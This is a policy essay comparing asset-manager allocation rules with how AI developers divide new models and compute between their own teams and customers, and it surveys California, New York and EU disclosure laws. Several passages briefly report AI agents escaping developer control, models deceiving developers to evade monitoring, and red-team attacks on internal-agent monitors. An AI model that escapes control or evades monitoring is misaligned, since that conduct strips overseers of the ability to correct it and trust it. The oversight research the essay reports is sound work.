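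### Policies that nobody enforced

World Tree and Western Asset both had written policies against what the SEC accused their managers of doing.

World Tree's compliance manual required the firm to write down each account's shares before placing a combined order, or to divide the shares pro rata by account size. It also required the firm to keep the records. Perkins was responsible for checking that no client was at a systematic disadvantage, so he was checking his own conduct. Gilmore, the compliance officer, might have stopped him, but she owned 40% of the firm and some of the favored accounts were hers.

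The manual also made the SEC's case easier. It barred Perkins and Gilmore from trading in the same securities as their clients, and the firm told clients much the same thing in its Form ADV. But the couple's accounts had taken shares from the same combined orders as their clients' accounts. The SEC could prove the Form ADV statement false from the documents and trading records, without any statistics. Gilmore was found not liable for helping with the cherry-picking, but she still had to pay her penalty for the misleading disclosures.

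In a 2018 training session, Western Asset's compliance officer warned staff that regulators look at time stamps and might conclude that "you only allocated after you saw what the market did." In August 2021, he sent investment staff, including Leech, an email that cited three earlier cherry-picking cases. In 2022, he described a trade placed at 8 a.m. and allocated at noon, and asked how the firm could prove that the market hadn't influenced the allocation.

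Most of the firm's other managers named the accounts for a trade before placing it or soon afterward. According to Nicholson's *Western Asset Management to Pay $100M SEC Penalty Over Cherry-Picking Scheme*, Leech didn't, and several people in supervision and compliance knew it. The SEC found that the firm "did not take reasonable steps" to make him comply (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). Doing so would have meant confronting the chief investment officer, whose cash bonus was generally about half of the firm's profits.

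The written deadline was also weak. Nicholson reports that the firm's policies required allocations by the end of the day, while its training called for them "reasonably promptly after execution." A manager who allocated at 1 p.m. could meet the end-of-day deadline every day and still see the settlement price before choosing accounts. Western Asset's electronic system already let managers name the accounts before they placed a trade, but the firm let Leech keep using the telephone.

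## Does the comparison with asset managers hold?

Western Asset's clients had a legal right to loyalty, though nobody enforced it for years, while Anthropic's customers have no such right. Anthropic could announce that its own researchers and products will always come first, and it would probably break no law as long as it kept its existing contracts. AI developers therefore can't copy all of the asset managers' rules, but only some of those rules depend on loyalty. Others address the temptation to divide something scarce after finding out what it is worth, which an AI developer faces whatever it owes its customers.

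### The analogy part by part

| | Asset manager | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Loyalty to each client | Contract terms and an honest description |
| Scarce thing | Shares at a good price | Compute, and the advantage of having a model first |
| Owner | The clients own the money and what it buys | The developer owns the model and owns or rents the chips |
| When the value becomes known | Within hours, from a public price | Over weeks or months, mostly from the developer's own tests |
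| Records | The broker keeps a separate copy | Mostly the developer's own logs |

Compute is the closest match to the shares in a combined order. If a developer has 1,000 chips but its researchers want 700 and its customers need 600, pro rata allocation gives the researchers about 538 and the customers about 462. But researchers can distort this split more easily than an asset manager can. A manager that inflates its order risks getting more shares than it wants if the broker fills the order. A research team that asks for 2,000 chips takes no such risk, because it can nearly always find more experiments to run. Its request would cut the customers' share to about 231 chips.

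Developers can't divide a model pro rata, as asset managers divide investments among clients, because 40% of a model is useless to everyone. The scarce resource is the head start from having the model early, and developers can't divide that pro rata either.

A model's value is also harder to determine. A new model has no public closing price to check an allocation against, and some of its abilities become apparent only after months of use.

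Developers could keep better records than many asset managers do, because every request to a model passes through a computer that can log the time and the account, whereas Leech phoned in his orders. But nobody else has a copy of those records. Charles Schwab noticed World Tree's allocations because the trades went through its own systems. Amazon and Google know how many chips Anthropic rents from them, but probably not whose work runs on them.

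### The developer owns what it sells

A pension fund hands over its savings to an asset manager, lets the manager decide what to buy, and bears the losses. The law requires the manager to be loyal to the fund because the fund has given up control of its own property.

An asset manager's clients entrust it with their money, whereas an AI developer's customers buy tokens, get them within seconds, and can switch to a competitor the next day. The developer raised the money for the model and would have lost it if the training had failed. It doesn't cheat its customers by keeping its best model for itself, just as a baker doesn't cheat his by taking the best loaf home. Customers who want more than the service they now buy can negotiate and pay for it.

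This objection holds for most customers, so developers have no general duty to put them first. Such a duty could even do harm, because it would make it harder for a developer to withhold a dangerous model that its customers wanted.

The comparison holds better for a business that has committed to several years of spending in return for a lower price and has built its software around Claude. That business has money at stake and can't easily leave. It still isn't a client in the asset manager's sense, but it depends on decisions Anthropic will make after the business has signed.

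The objection is even weaker when a model makes choices for its user. Someone who asks an AI agent to pick a payment service has delegated a decision, much as the pension fund has, and the developer may earn more from one answer than from another. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose that developers record which tools a model could have chosen, which it chose, and whether a commercial relationship influenced the choice. Making choices for users is the part of a developer's business that most resembles investment advice, though it concerns what the model recommends rather than who gets the model.

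### Where a narrower duty could come from

Contract law already has an allocation rule for sellers that run short, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules on sales that nearly every US state has adopted. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*. If an unexpected event leaves a seller able to fill only part of its orders, it must divide what it has among its customers in a way that is "fair and reasonable." It may include regular customers without contracts in the division, as well as its own needs for further manufacturing. It must tell buyers in good time how much they can expect.

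American courts have given sellers a lot of room under this rule. During the gasoline shortage of 1973, Atlantic Richfield based each dealer's supply on what that dealer had bought in the same month of 1972, and a court accepted this even though some dealers ran out in the first week of every month. But another court ruled against Sharon Steel, which had cut shipments to a customer with a contract while supplying a subsidiary it had just set up. Sharon had also kept accepting orders when it knew raw materials were short, so it couldn't use the shortage as an excuse.

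An AI developer's research resembles a seller's further manufacturing, which the rule lets the seller count alongside its customers' orders. A new in-house product that takes capacity from existing customers looks more like Sharon's subsidiary. However, the rule covers goods, and access to a model is probably a service. The rule also excuses a seller only from promises it has made, and Anthropic's terms promise little and let the company limit access. So the rule is a good model for a contract clause, but few customers could rely on it today.

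The ban on deceptive practices is easier to apply. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company may not mislead customers about something that would matter to a reasonable buyer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to show a fiduciary duty. A developer that advertised equal service for its own coding tool and its customers' tools, and then served its own tool first, would be an obvious target for the FTC. But a developer that never claims to treat anyone equally doesn't deceive customers by favoring itself.

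Securities law now covers Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company can't mislead investors about how it divides its compute if the division would matter to them. Customers can read what Anthropic tells investors, but Anthropic doesn't owe them this duty, and the two groups may want different things. For example, a truthful statement that research always gets compute first would satisfy securities law and might please shareholders.

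Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, including customers, and the public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a customer couldn't use it to demand a fair allocation policy. But directors have wide discretion over the balancing, and could use the duty to defend such a policy if it reduced profits.

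American competition law offers even less. Besanson and Celani cite the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Trinko*, which reinforced the limits on forcing companies to do business with competitors. Also, no AI developer clearly has a monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model access at 40%, below the level US courts usually treat as monopoly power.

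They worry instead about a "serial monopoly," in which one company after another dominates for a few months after releasing a strong model. A lawsuit would be far too slow to address this. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that case-by-case antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies, and by then the model in dispute would be obsolete.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a new duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care would require developers to avoid careless harm, but it wouldn't govern how they divide chips or whether their own drug designers may use a model before customers do.

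### The closest thing to cherry-picking

An AI developer would come close to cherry-picking if it saw what a new model could do and then decided which uses to sell and which to keep for itself.

Suppose exclusive use of a new model will turn out to be worth $1 billion in one field and $10 million in each of nine others. If the developer has to choose which field to keep before it has tested the model, its choice is worth $109 million on average, compared with $1 billion if it can test first.

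There is no documented case of a developer doing this. The closest is from June 2026, when Anthropic restricted the use of its model for biology while its own protein designers had the full model, but nothing suggests that it did so because the drug results were good.

An honest developer has to test a model before deciding what to release, whereas an honest asset manager never needs to see the closing price before allocating a trade. The tests that show a model can design a drug may also show that it can help design a pathogen. A strict rule against deciding with hindsight would therefore prevent safety testing. A developer could instead write down beforehand which test results would justify a restriction, then record when it got the results and when it decided.

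Someone could also look for a pattern afterward. Suppose a developer restricts 5 of 20 fields and has businesses of its own in 6 of them. If it had chosen the restricted fields at random, the chance that at least 4 would overlap with its businesses is about 1.4%. But dangerous fields can also be profitable, as drug design is, so the overlap could be innocent. And if the developer simply kept the same restrictions across several versions of a model, those versions would not be separate evidence.

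### Which of the asset managers' rules carry over

| Asset managers' rule | Use for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Write the allocation down first | Works for compute. For restrictions on a model, the developer can fix the criteria but not the outcome |
| Record the times | Works for first staff use, test results, restrictions and release |
| Disclose conflicts | Works, since customers can use the information to choose a supplier |
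| Have someone review exceptions | Works if the reviewer doesn't report to the head of research |
| Test the results afterward | Works for speed and refused requests. Weak for access to models, because there are so few of them |
| Allocate pro rata | Possible for compute if something limits each request. Meaningless for a model |
| Don't put yourself ahead of the client | Doesn't carry over without a duty of loyalty |

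Most of the rules that carry over are about procedure. They would expose a developer that departed from its own policy, but they don't determine what a fair policy would be. Industries in which companies own what they sell but still have to share it with competitors are a useful guide to that.

### Owners that have to share

In the early 1990s many American utilities owned both power plants and the lines that rival plants needed to reach buyers. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered them to carry other companies' electricity on published terms and to follow the same terms for their own wholesale sales. A companion order made them post the spare capacity on their lines online and separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power. Utilities could still reserve capacity for their existing retail customers. They also had considerable freedom in how they calculated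 the capacity left for others, so the commission tightened the rules for that in 2007.

Britain went further with telephone lines. In 2005 BT, which owned most of them, made a binding commitment to the regulator to supply its own retail business and its competitors with the same products, at the same prices and on the same timescales, through the same ordering systems. Regulators call this equivalence of inputs. Its main advantage is that a slow ordering system also hurts BT's own salespeople. For an AI developer such as Anthropic, it would require Claude Code to use the same API as Cursor, with the same limits, and to get each new model on the same day.

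The European Union applies a similar idea to large platforms through its Digital Markets Act. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains a decision of July 16, 2026 about AI assistants on Android phones. Google must open 11 Android features to competing assistants. If it adds a function to one of those features, competitors must get it at the same time as Google's own services on the device. Competitors must also get equal performance from the small AI models built into Android.

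That is the clearest existing rule against a deployment lag, but it is narrow, because an unreleased Gemini model that Google's researchers use in a data center isn't an Android feature. According to its *DMA Review*, the European Commission reviewed the whole law in 2026 and proposed no revision, though it will consider whether to bring some AI services under the law as virtual assistants.

In June 2026, US senators revived a bill that would stop large platforms from favoring their own products in ways that materially harm competition. It would apply to companies with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and enough American users, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so the bill wouldn't cover the company at its present size.

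### Neutrality for AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan want a rule written specifically for AI. A developer that sells access to a model couldn't unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or the versions they can use. It could still charge more for better service if it made everyone the same offer. The rule would also cover favoritism toward companies the developer has invested in. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in the legal software company Harvey, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal startups.

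One part of their sample statute forbids a developer to favor its affiliates when it divides limited computing power. This worry has a precedent, since the FTC found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for its best chips in order to serve a partner that was a big AI developer.

The proposal is less clear about the developer itself. Its stated principle covers the developer's own uses, but the sample text protects "customers" and restricts favoring an affiliated "person." Claude Code's team is part of Anthropic, so a court might decide that it is neither. Researchers training the next model are even further from being customers, and their chips aren't serving a model to anyone. As drafted, the rule probably wouldn't govern how a developer divides chips between research and customers.

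The meaning of "similarly situated" is also open to dispute. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. But Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI wasn't in the same situation as an independent one.

Brookings recommends the same kind of rule. It thinks banning developers from making applications would be senseless, because developers bring useful skills to that market. It also thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

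Besanson and Celani suggest that an auditor check for favoritism by comparing how fast the developer's own applications and its customers' applications get answers in the same region, under the same load and at the same level of service. A gap of more than 15% that persisted over a week would need an explanation. Suppose 95% of requests from a developer's own coding tool finish within 10 seconds, while 95% of a competitor's finish within 12. If that 20% gap persisted, the auditor would flag it. The developer might have a good explanation, such as its tool running in the same building as the model.

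Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models when a developer would profit from such a gap. In simplified form, it pays to serve one's own application better if

*a m S*[(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *L*.

Here *a* is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, *m* is the developer's profit per user, *S* is the market share of the developer's application, and *s* is each rival's share. *L* measures the API revenue the developer loses when worse service drives rivals away. If *a* is 0.5, *m* is $10, *S* is 30% and *s* is 10%, the left side is 1.2. Favoritism is then profitable if *L* is 0.9 but not if it is 1.5, so customers who can leave easily are safer.

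In this example, seven-eighths of the left side comes from improving the developer's own application and one-eighth from making rivals worse, so a measured gap doesn't necessarily mean sabotage. However, the model has only one supplier. Real customers can choose among several, which should make favoritism less profitable than in the model.

Besanson treats restricted access to a stronger model as a separate problem, with Mythos Preview as the example. Competition among models on general sale doesn't erode the advantage this access gives, so it can last longer. A speed test wouldn't detect the advantage, since those with access and those without might get equally fast answers from very different models.

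### Security, investment and supervision

Any neutrality rule for AI needs an exception for security, which a developer may be able to use to favor itself. Ramzanali and Rajan's text lets a developer protect against malicious or illegal activity. It's unclear whether that would cover withholding biology capabilities from an honest startup as a precaution.

The Android decision shows how large an exception can become. Google may limit five features to assistants that pass a certification. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that these are roughly the features a competitor needs most, and that conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are hard for a regulator to check. Google also approves the outside certifiers, whereas the Commission's earlier Apple decision refused to let the platform's owner choose who benefits. But the new decision requires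 Google's conditions to be objective, bars it from adding commercial requirements, and entitles applicants to an answer within four weeks. An assistant that can operate every app on a phone is also a bigger risk than the headphones and watches at issue in Apple's case.

A second worry is that companies will invest less if they have to share the results. During the US debate over broadband neutrality, Fortune's *An open internet* (2015) warned that uncertain rules could "dampen incentives to innovate and invest." This is a strong argument against making developers share every new model at once, because the head start is part of what pays for the research, but a much weaker one against equal treatment in the queue for a model already on sale. Application makers also have to invest, and in Besanson's model they put less effort into their products when they get worse service, because fewer users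 will reward it.

Supervision costs money as well. *Keeping the Gate* contrasts "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders spot problems and complain, with "police patrols," in which the regulator has to look for problems itself. It criticizes the Commission for moving toward patrols by making fewer of Google's compliance reports public. API customers can report slow service because they can time their own requests, but someone still has to compare those times with the developer's. Outsiders can't report problems with an internal model that they don't know exists.

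### Which rule fits which resource

The telephone rule works well for deciding when competing products get a new model. A developer's own coding tool and its customers' tools could get each new model on the same day. The rule can't apply to safety testing, because someone at the developer has to use the model first. Applying it to research would force the developer to share its models before they were ready. Recorded dates and waiting periods suit those uses better.

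For capability, something like the Android certification fits best, with published conditions, a deadline and certifiers whom the developer doesn't choose. It would be fairer still if the developer's own commercial teams had to meet the same conditions. Anthropic's drug designers would then need to pass the same vetting as an outside laboratory. Writing the criteria before testing would also make it harder for a developer to keep a field for itself because it proved profitable.

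Allocating computing capacity is most like allocating electricity transmission. A developer could publish its priorities, put its own products in the same queue as its customers, and state in advance how much it reserves for research. Under contract law's shortage rule, customers should also hear early how much they will get. Neither model determines how large the research reservation should be. Regulators could compare a utility's reservation with what its existing customers were likely to use, but AI researchers can use almost any number of chips.

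## What must developers already disclose about internal use?

Most of these fairness rules depend on a few basic facts, such as when staff began using a model and how much compute researchers get. Customers mostly can't learn those facts from the reports that developers must file under laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws all touch on internal deployment, but lawmakers wrote them to prevent catastrophes rather than to regulate who gets a model first.

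### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from its own use of its models. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally." Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

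A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Losses in share value don't count. A developer that kept its best model from its customers for a year would not have to report it, even if several of those customers went bankrupt.

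The public doesn't see the quarterly summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require a similar report on internal use.

Customers get a transparency report when a developer releases a model. It includes the release date, the intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions," which arguably covers a safeguard like the one Anthropic meant to hide in Fable 5. It doesn't have to include the date when staff began using the model, and developers don't have to produce a report for a model that never leaves the company.

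The law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures," according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. A violation costs at most $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Only the attorney general can sue.

A developer can also be fined for breaking its own published framework, which outsiders can use to check its conduct. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance." The group would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had used the model only internally.

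### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has had to report under it yet. A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

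The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and much of its wording. Large developers will send their summaries every quarter to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, unless that office agrees to another schedule. These summaries are confidential too. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

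Large developers also have to register under New York's RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on November 10 and that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. The registration form identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models.

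New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials in other states, but customers still wouldn't see the reports.

The office's power to write new rules could matter more to customers. The office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency." It could probably justify making developers publish the date when extensive internal use began, since that is when a model starts doing real work without outside scrutiny. It would find it harder to justify using a safety law to make a developer reveal whether its own coding tool gets chips before its customers' tools do.

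### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how developers that sign it will comply. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk," broadly the most capable ones.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Kwon and Casper explain that it covers a general-purpose model once the developer places it "on the market." Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. Staff usually work with a model through such a system, with tools and access to code, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internally deployed models. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but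 they argue that developing the next commercial model doesn't qualify.

A developer that places a covered model on the market must give regulators a detailed Model Report. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code requires this report to cover the model's past and planned uses, such as any role in developing other models. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a history of internal deployment.

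Kwon and Casper nevertheless think that regulators will mostly see only a high-level safety framework for models used only internally, because the Model Report is required when a model is placed on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their broader reading of the Act. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. Until a regulator or court settles the question, developers have an obvious reason to prefer the narrower reading, under which internal use does not count.

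| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports on internal use | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | Developers of models with systemic risk, with details in a code that binds its signatories |
| What they report | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same | How the model has been used, if a Model Report is due |
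| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | At market placement, then after material changes |
| Does the public see it? | No | No | Not in full |

### What regulators can still miss

Unclear scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper find in these laws. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. Suppose 50 researchers run a new model around the clock for a month, while 5,000 employees each try another model once. The first model does far more work despite having fewer users, and a developer could argue that neither use is "extensive." A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request,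 but its ban on deploying models that don't comply applies only when a model leaves the company.

Another gap comes from assessing a model at a single point in time. A company can retrain an internal model every day because no customers need a stable version. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough, in the company's own judgment, to require a new disclosure.

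Quarterly reports are also infrequent compared with the lag between staff and customer access. If a developer files every 91 days, a 42-day period of staff-only use, like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, has a 54% chance of falling entirely between two filings. The state would then learn of this use only after customers had the model, if at all.

Finally, regulators lack information about internal models. When a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. An internal model gets no such outside scrutiny, so a regulator may not know what to ask for. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, but California and New York will rely on summaries that developers write, with no independent way to check them.

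California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, suggests how much developers can leave undisclosed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had been "extensive and transparent" in its response to the Hugging Face attack, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

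No court has tested the allegation yet. But SB 53 wouldn't necessarily have required OpenAI to report the other incidents. Under that law, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify. The attorney general is suing under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

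### A fuller list of disclosures

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what these laws leave vague. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks," such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the developer's core systems, even if customers can also use it. This definition covers a model like Fable 5 when Anthropic's engineers use it for research, but it would not cover a model that a developer withheld from customers and used only to design drugs.

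They propose disclosures in four categories and consider what might go wrong with each.

| Category | Examples | Main risks | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and the share of internal inference that runs on them | Rivals learn the company's strategy or speed up their own research | Publish rough figures, or wait a little |
| Usage | The tasks models do, how long they work alone, and how often experts review changes to training code | Rivals learn its methods, or the company looks careless | Publish a summary and give evaluators the details |
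| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models and tests its safeguards | Attackers, or the models, learn how to evade them | Redact the details |
| Governance | Banned uses, and roughly how many employees have access | The company stops looking for problems it would have to reveal | Let outsiders review it confidentially |

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports to new sections in system cards, because a company publishes a system card only when it releases a model, and the card might leave out internal work unrelated to that model.

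They recommend starting with four disclosures that they consider valuable and fairly easy to make: the bad behavior a company watches for, its safeguards, expert review of changes to training code, and how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models. Customers would learn a lot from the last one about how far behind they are.

They would learn less from the compute figure, because it covers only internal inference. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 chips, and one uses 100 for its staff's inference while the other uses 600. If 80% of each company's internal inference runs on internal models, both report 80%, although the second has far fewer chips left for customers and training.

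Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent accidents, since a dangerous model can do harm on its first day. But customers lack this information and need it to work out the deployment lag.

The worry that disclosure could affect competition deserves some weight. If OpenAI saw Anthropic suddenly move half its chips to internal research, OpenAI might do the same. A figure averaged over several months would reveal less about current plans, and Anthropic has already given investors a half-year figure of roughly this kind in its S-1.

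Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This argument is more convincing for safety than for allocation, because an accident may reveal a false claim about safeguards, while customers may never find out that they are waiting a little longer because a developer favors its own products.

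### What companies publish voluntarily

System cards have become partly compulsory because SB 53 requires a transparency report, and a developer can use a system card as that report. But developers still choose whether to describe how their staff used a model before release. Anthropic disclosed the date its staff first used Mythos Preview, but not the dates for the Fable models that followed.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports and lets some outsiders examine the evidence behind them. For a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" and answered its questions. David Rein of METR later spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR has since done its first risk assessment across companies, and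 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for the assessment.

Evaluators with this much access, including the three organizations to which Anthropic has given "employee-like access," might be able to compare staff's use of a model with customers'. But their published work has been about danger and the pace of progress, and companies can redact the evaluators' findings. Evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill for access may also be reluctant to ask unwelcome questions about how it treats customers.

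In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it would require a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. At each review, somebody also decides who may use the model. If OpenAI published the dates of both decisions, customers could work out the deployment lag between staff use and release.

### Who gets the model or the compute first, and why?

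The table checks each rule and practice against the question that matters most for fair allocation.

| Rule or practice | Who gets the model first? | Who gets compute first? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, only the release date is public | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No, though the state could add rules | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Partly, but regulators get the details | No | No |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Partly, without dates | Only the split within internal inference | No |
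| System cards | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, for safety restrictions |
| Anthropic's risk reports and outside evaluators | Not as a rule | No | Only where it concerns risk |
| OpenAI's reviews | Staff before customers | No | Only the safety reasons |

The compute column has the fewest entries. The two best public sources on compute are Anthropic's S-1, written for investors, and Altman's 2025 post, which ranked OpenAI's customers but left out research. No rule about AI required either document.

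SB 53 gives some protection against developers lying about why they withhold a model. It forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company that called a model too dangerous to sell, when it wanted to keep the profits, might break the law. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a model that can design drugs usually carries some biological risk. The attorney general would need evidence of what managers believed, such as internal emails.

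A company that gives no reason does not run this risk. An asset manager must say in its brochure whether it buys the same stocks as its clients, but no rule requires Anthropic to tell Cursor whether the Claude Code team gets new models before Cursor does.

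## What would a fair allocation policy for an AI developer say?

Anthropic could tell Cursor which team gets its new models first, even though no rule requires it to. It could put this in an allocation policy, which is a written rule, set in advance, for dividing something scarce. American asset managers have had to keep such policies for more than 20 years. No AI developer, regulator or standards body appears to have published one that covers both who gets access to models and how compute is divided between a developer's own work and its customers'.

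Some published proposals cover parts of a fair allocation policy. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Kembery and Reed called developers' procedures for deciding who gets what kind of access "ad hoc, opaque," and wanted companies to publish better ones. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a single format for reports on internal use that would suit California, New York and the EU, but those reports deal with risk rather than allocation. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate proposal, concerns the market for consumers' AI agents, according to *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, although the Act's full name includes the word "Nondiscriminatory."

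The sample statute by Ramzanali and Rajan comes closest to a fair allocation policy. It would make developers publish how they prioritize access to a model, though it probably wouldn't cover the developers' own research.

A fuller policy could have eight clauses. In the table, "finance" marks ideas that come from the rules for asset managers and that nobody seems to have proposed for AI developers in this form.

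| Clause | What the developer commits to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Register of models | Publish when staff began using each model and when customers got it | Finance. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long models had been in use |
| Classes of internal use | Label each project as safety research, capability research, own products or general operations | Partly proposed, and Anthropic already singles out capability research |
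| Reasons for delay | Give a reason from a fixed list, and renew it every 60 days | Kembery and Reed propose published procedures. The list and the renewal are new |
| Priority in shortages | Publish the order in advance, including research's share | Ramzanali and Rajan for customers, finance for research |
| Notice | Tell customers when their service gets weaker | Finance, though Anthropic did this for one safeguard after criticism |
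| Separation of staff | Keep people who can see customers' data off competing products | Ramzanali and Rajan would ban using the data. Separating the staff comes from finance |
| Exceptions log | Record each departure from the policy, with a reason and an approver | Finance |
| Independent review | Let someone outside research and products check all of this | Proposed for safety, extended here to allocation |

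### Dates and reasons

The register needs a clear starting date for internal use. The developer could count from the first day that either more than 50 employees outside the training team can use a model or the model accounts for more than 1% of the company's internal inference. These numbers are arbitrary, but any fixed number is easier to check than California's undefined "extensive" use.

A developer could make its lags look shorter by renaming models. Suppose staff start using a model called A on March 1. On April 20 the developer trains it a little further and calls the result B, and on May 1 it releases B. Customers waited 11 days for B, but 61 days for what was mostly the same model.

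The register should therefore group models that share the same pretraining and give the dates for each version. Giving only the group's first date could instead overstate the developer's head start, because the version staff had in March may have been much worse than the one customers got in May. If a developer releases only a distilled version of a large model, the large model should stay listed as unreleased.

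Developers will object that the register would reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details about related models could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release, and suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public later. An entry could become public when the model is released or 90 days after substantial internal use begins, whichever is earlier. If substantial internal use began on January 1, the entry would be public by April 1.

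Rivals would learn that the model exists and how long staff have had it, but not how to build it. That could still make them hurry, and the developer would lose some of the advantage of surprise. For most releases the developer would lose nothing, because the wait before release is probably shorter than 90 days and the entry would come out with the model.

Each entry would also give a reason for the delay, from a fixed list:

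- The developer hasn't finished testing the model for safety.
- Its safeguards against misuse or theft aren't ready.
- A government has ordered the delay.
- It lacks the compute to serve the model.
- It has decided to keep the model for commercial reasons.

The commercial reason belongs on the list because a developer owns its models and is entitled to keep them to itself. If the policy banned commercial delays, companies would have an incentive to describe them as safety delays.

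When a developer restricts access under a government order, part of the restriction may be the developer's own choice. The US order of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, but Anthropic suspended access for all its customers. An accurate entry would attribute foreign customers' loss of access to the order and American customers' to the way Anthropic complied. Suspending everyone may have been the only practical way to comply, but customers could still see from the entry which part of the delay the government had required.

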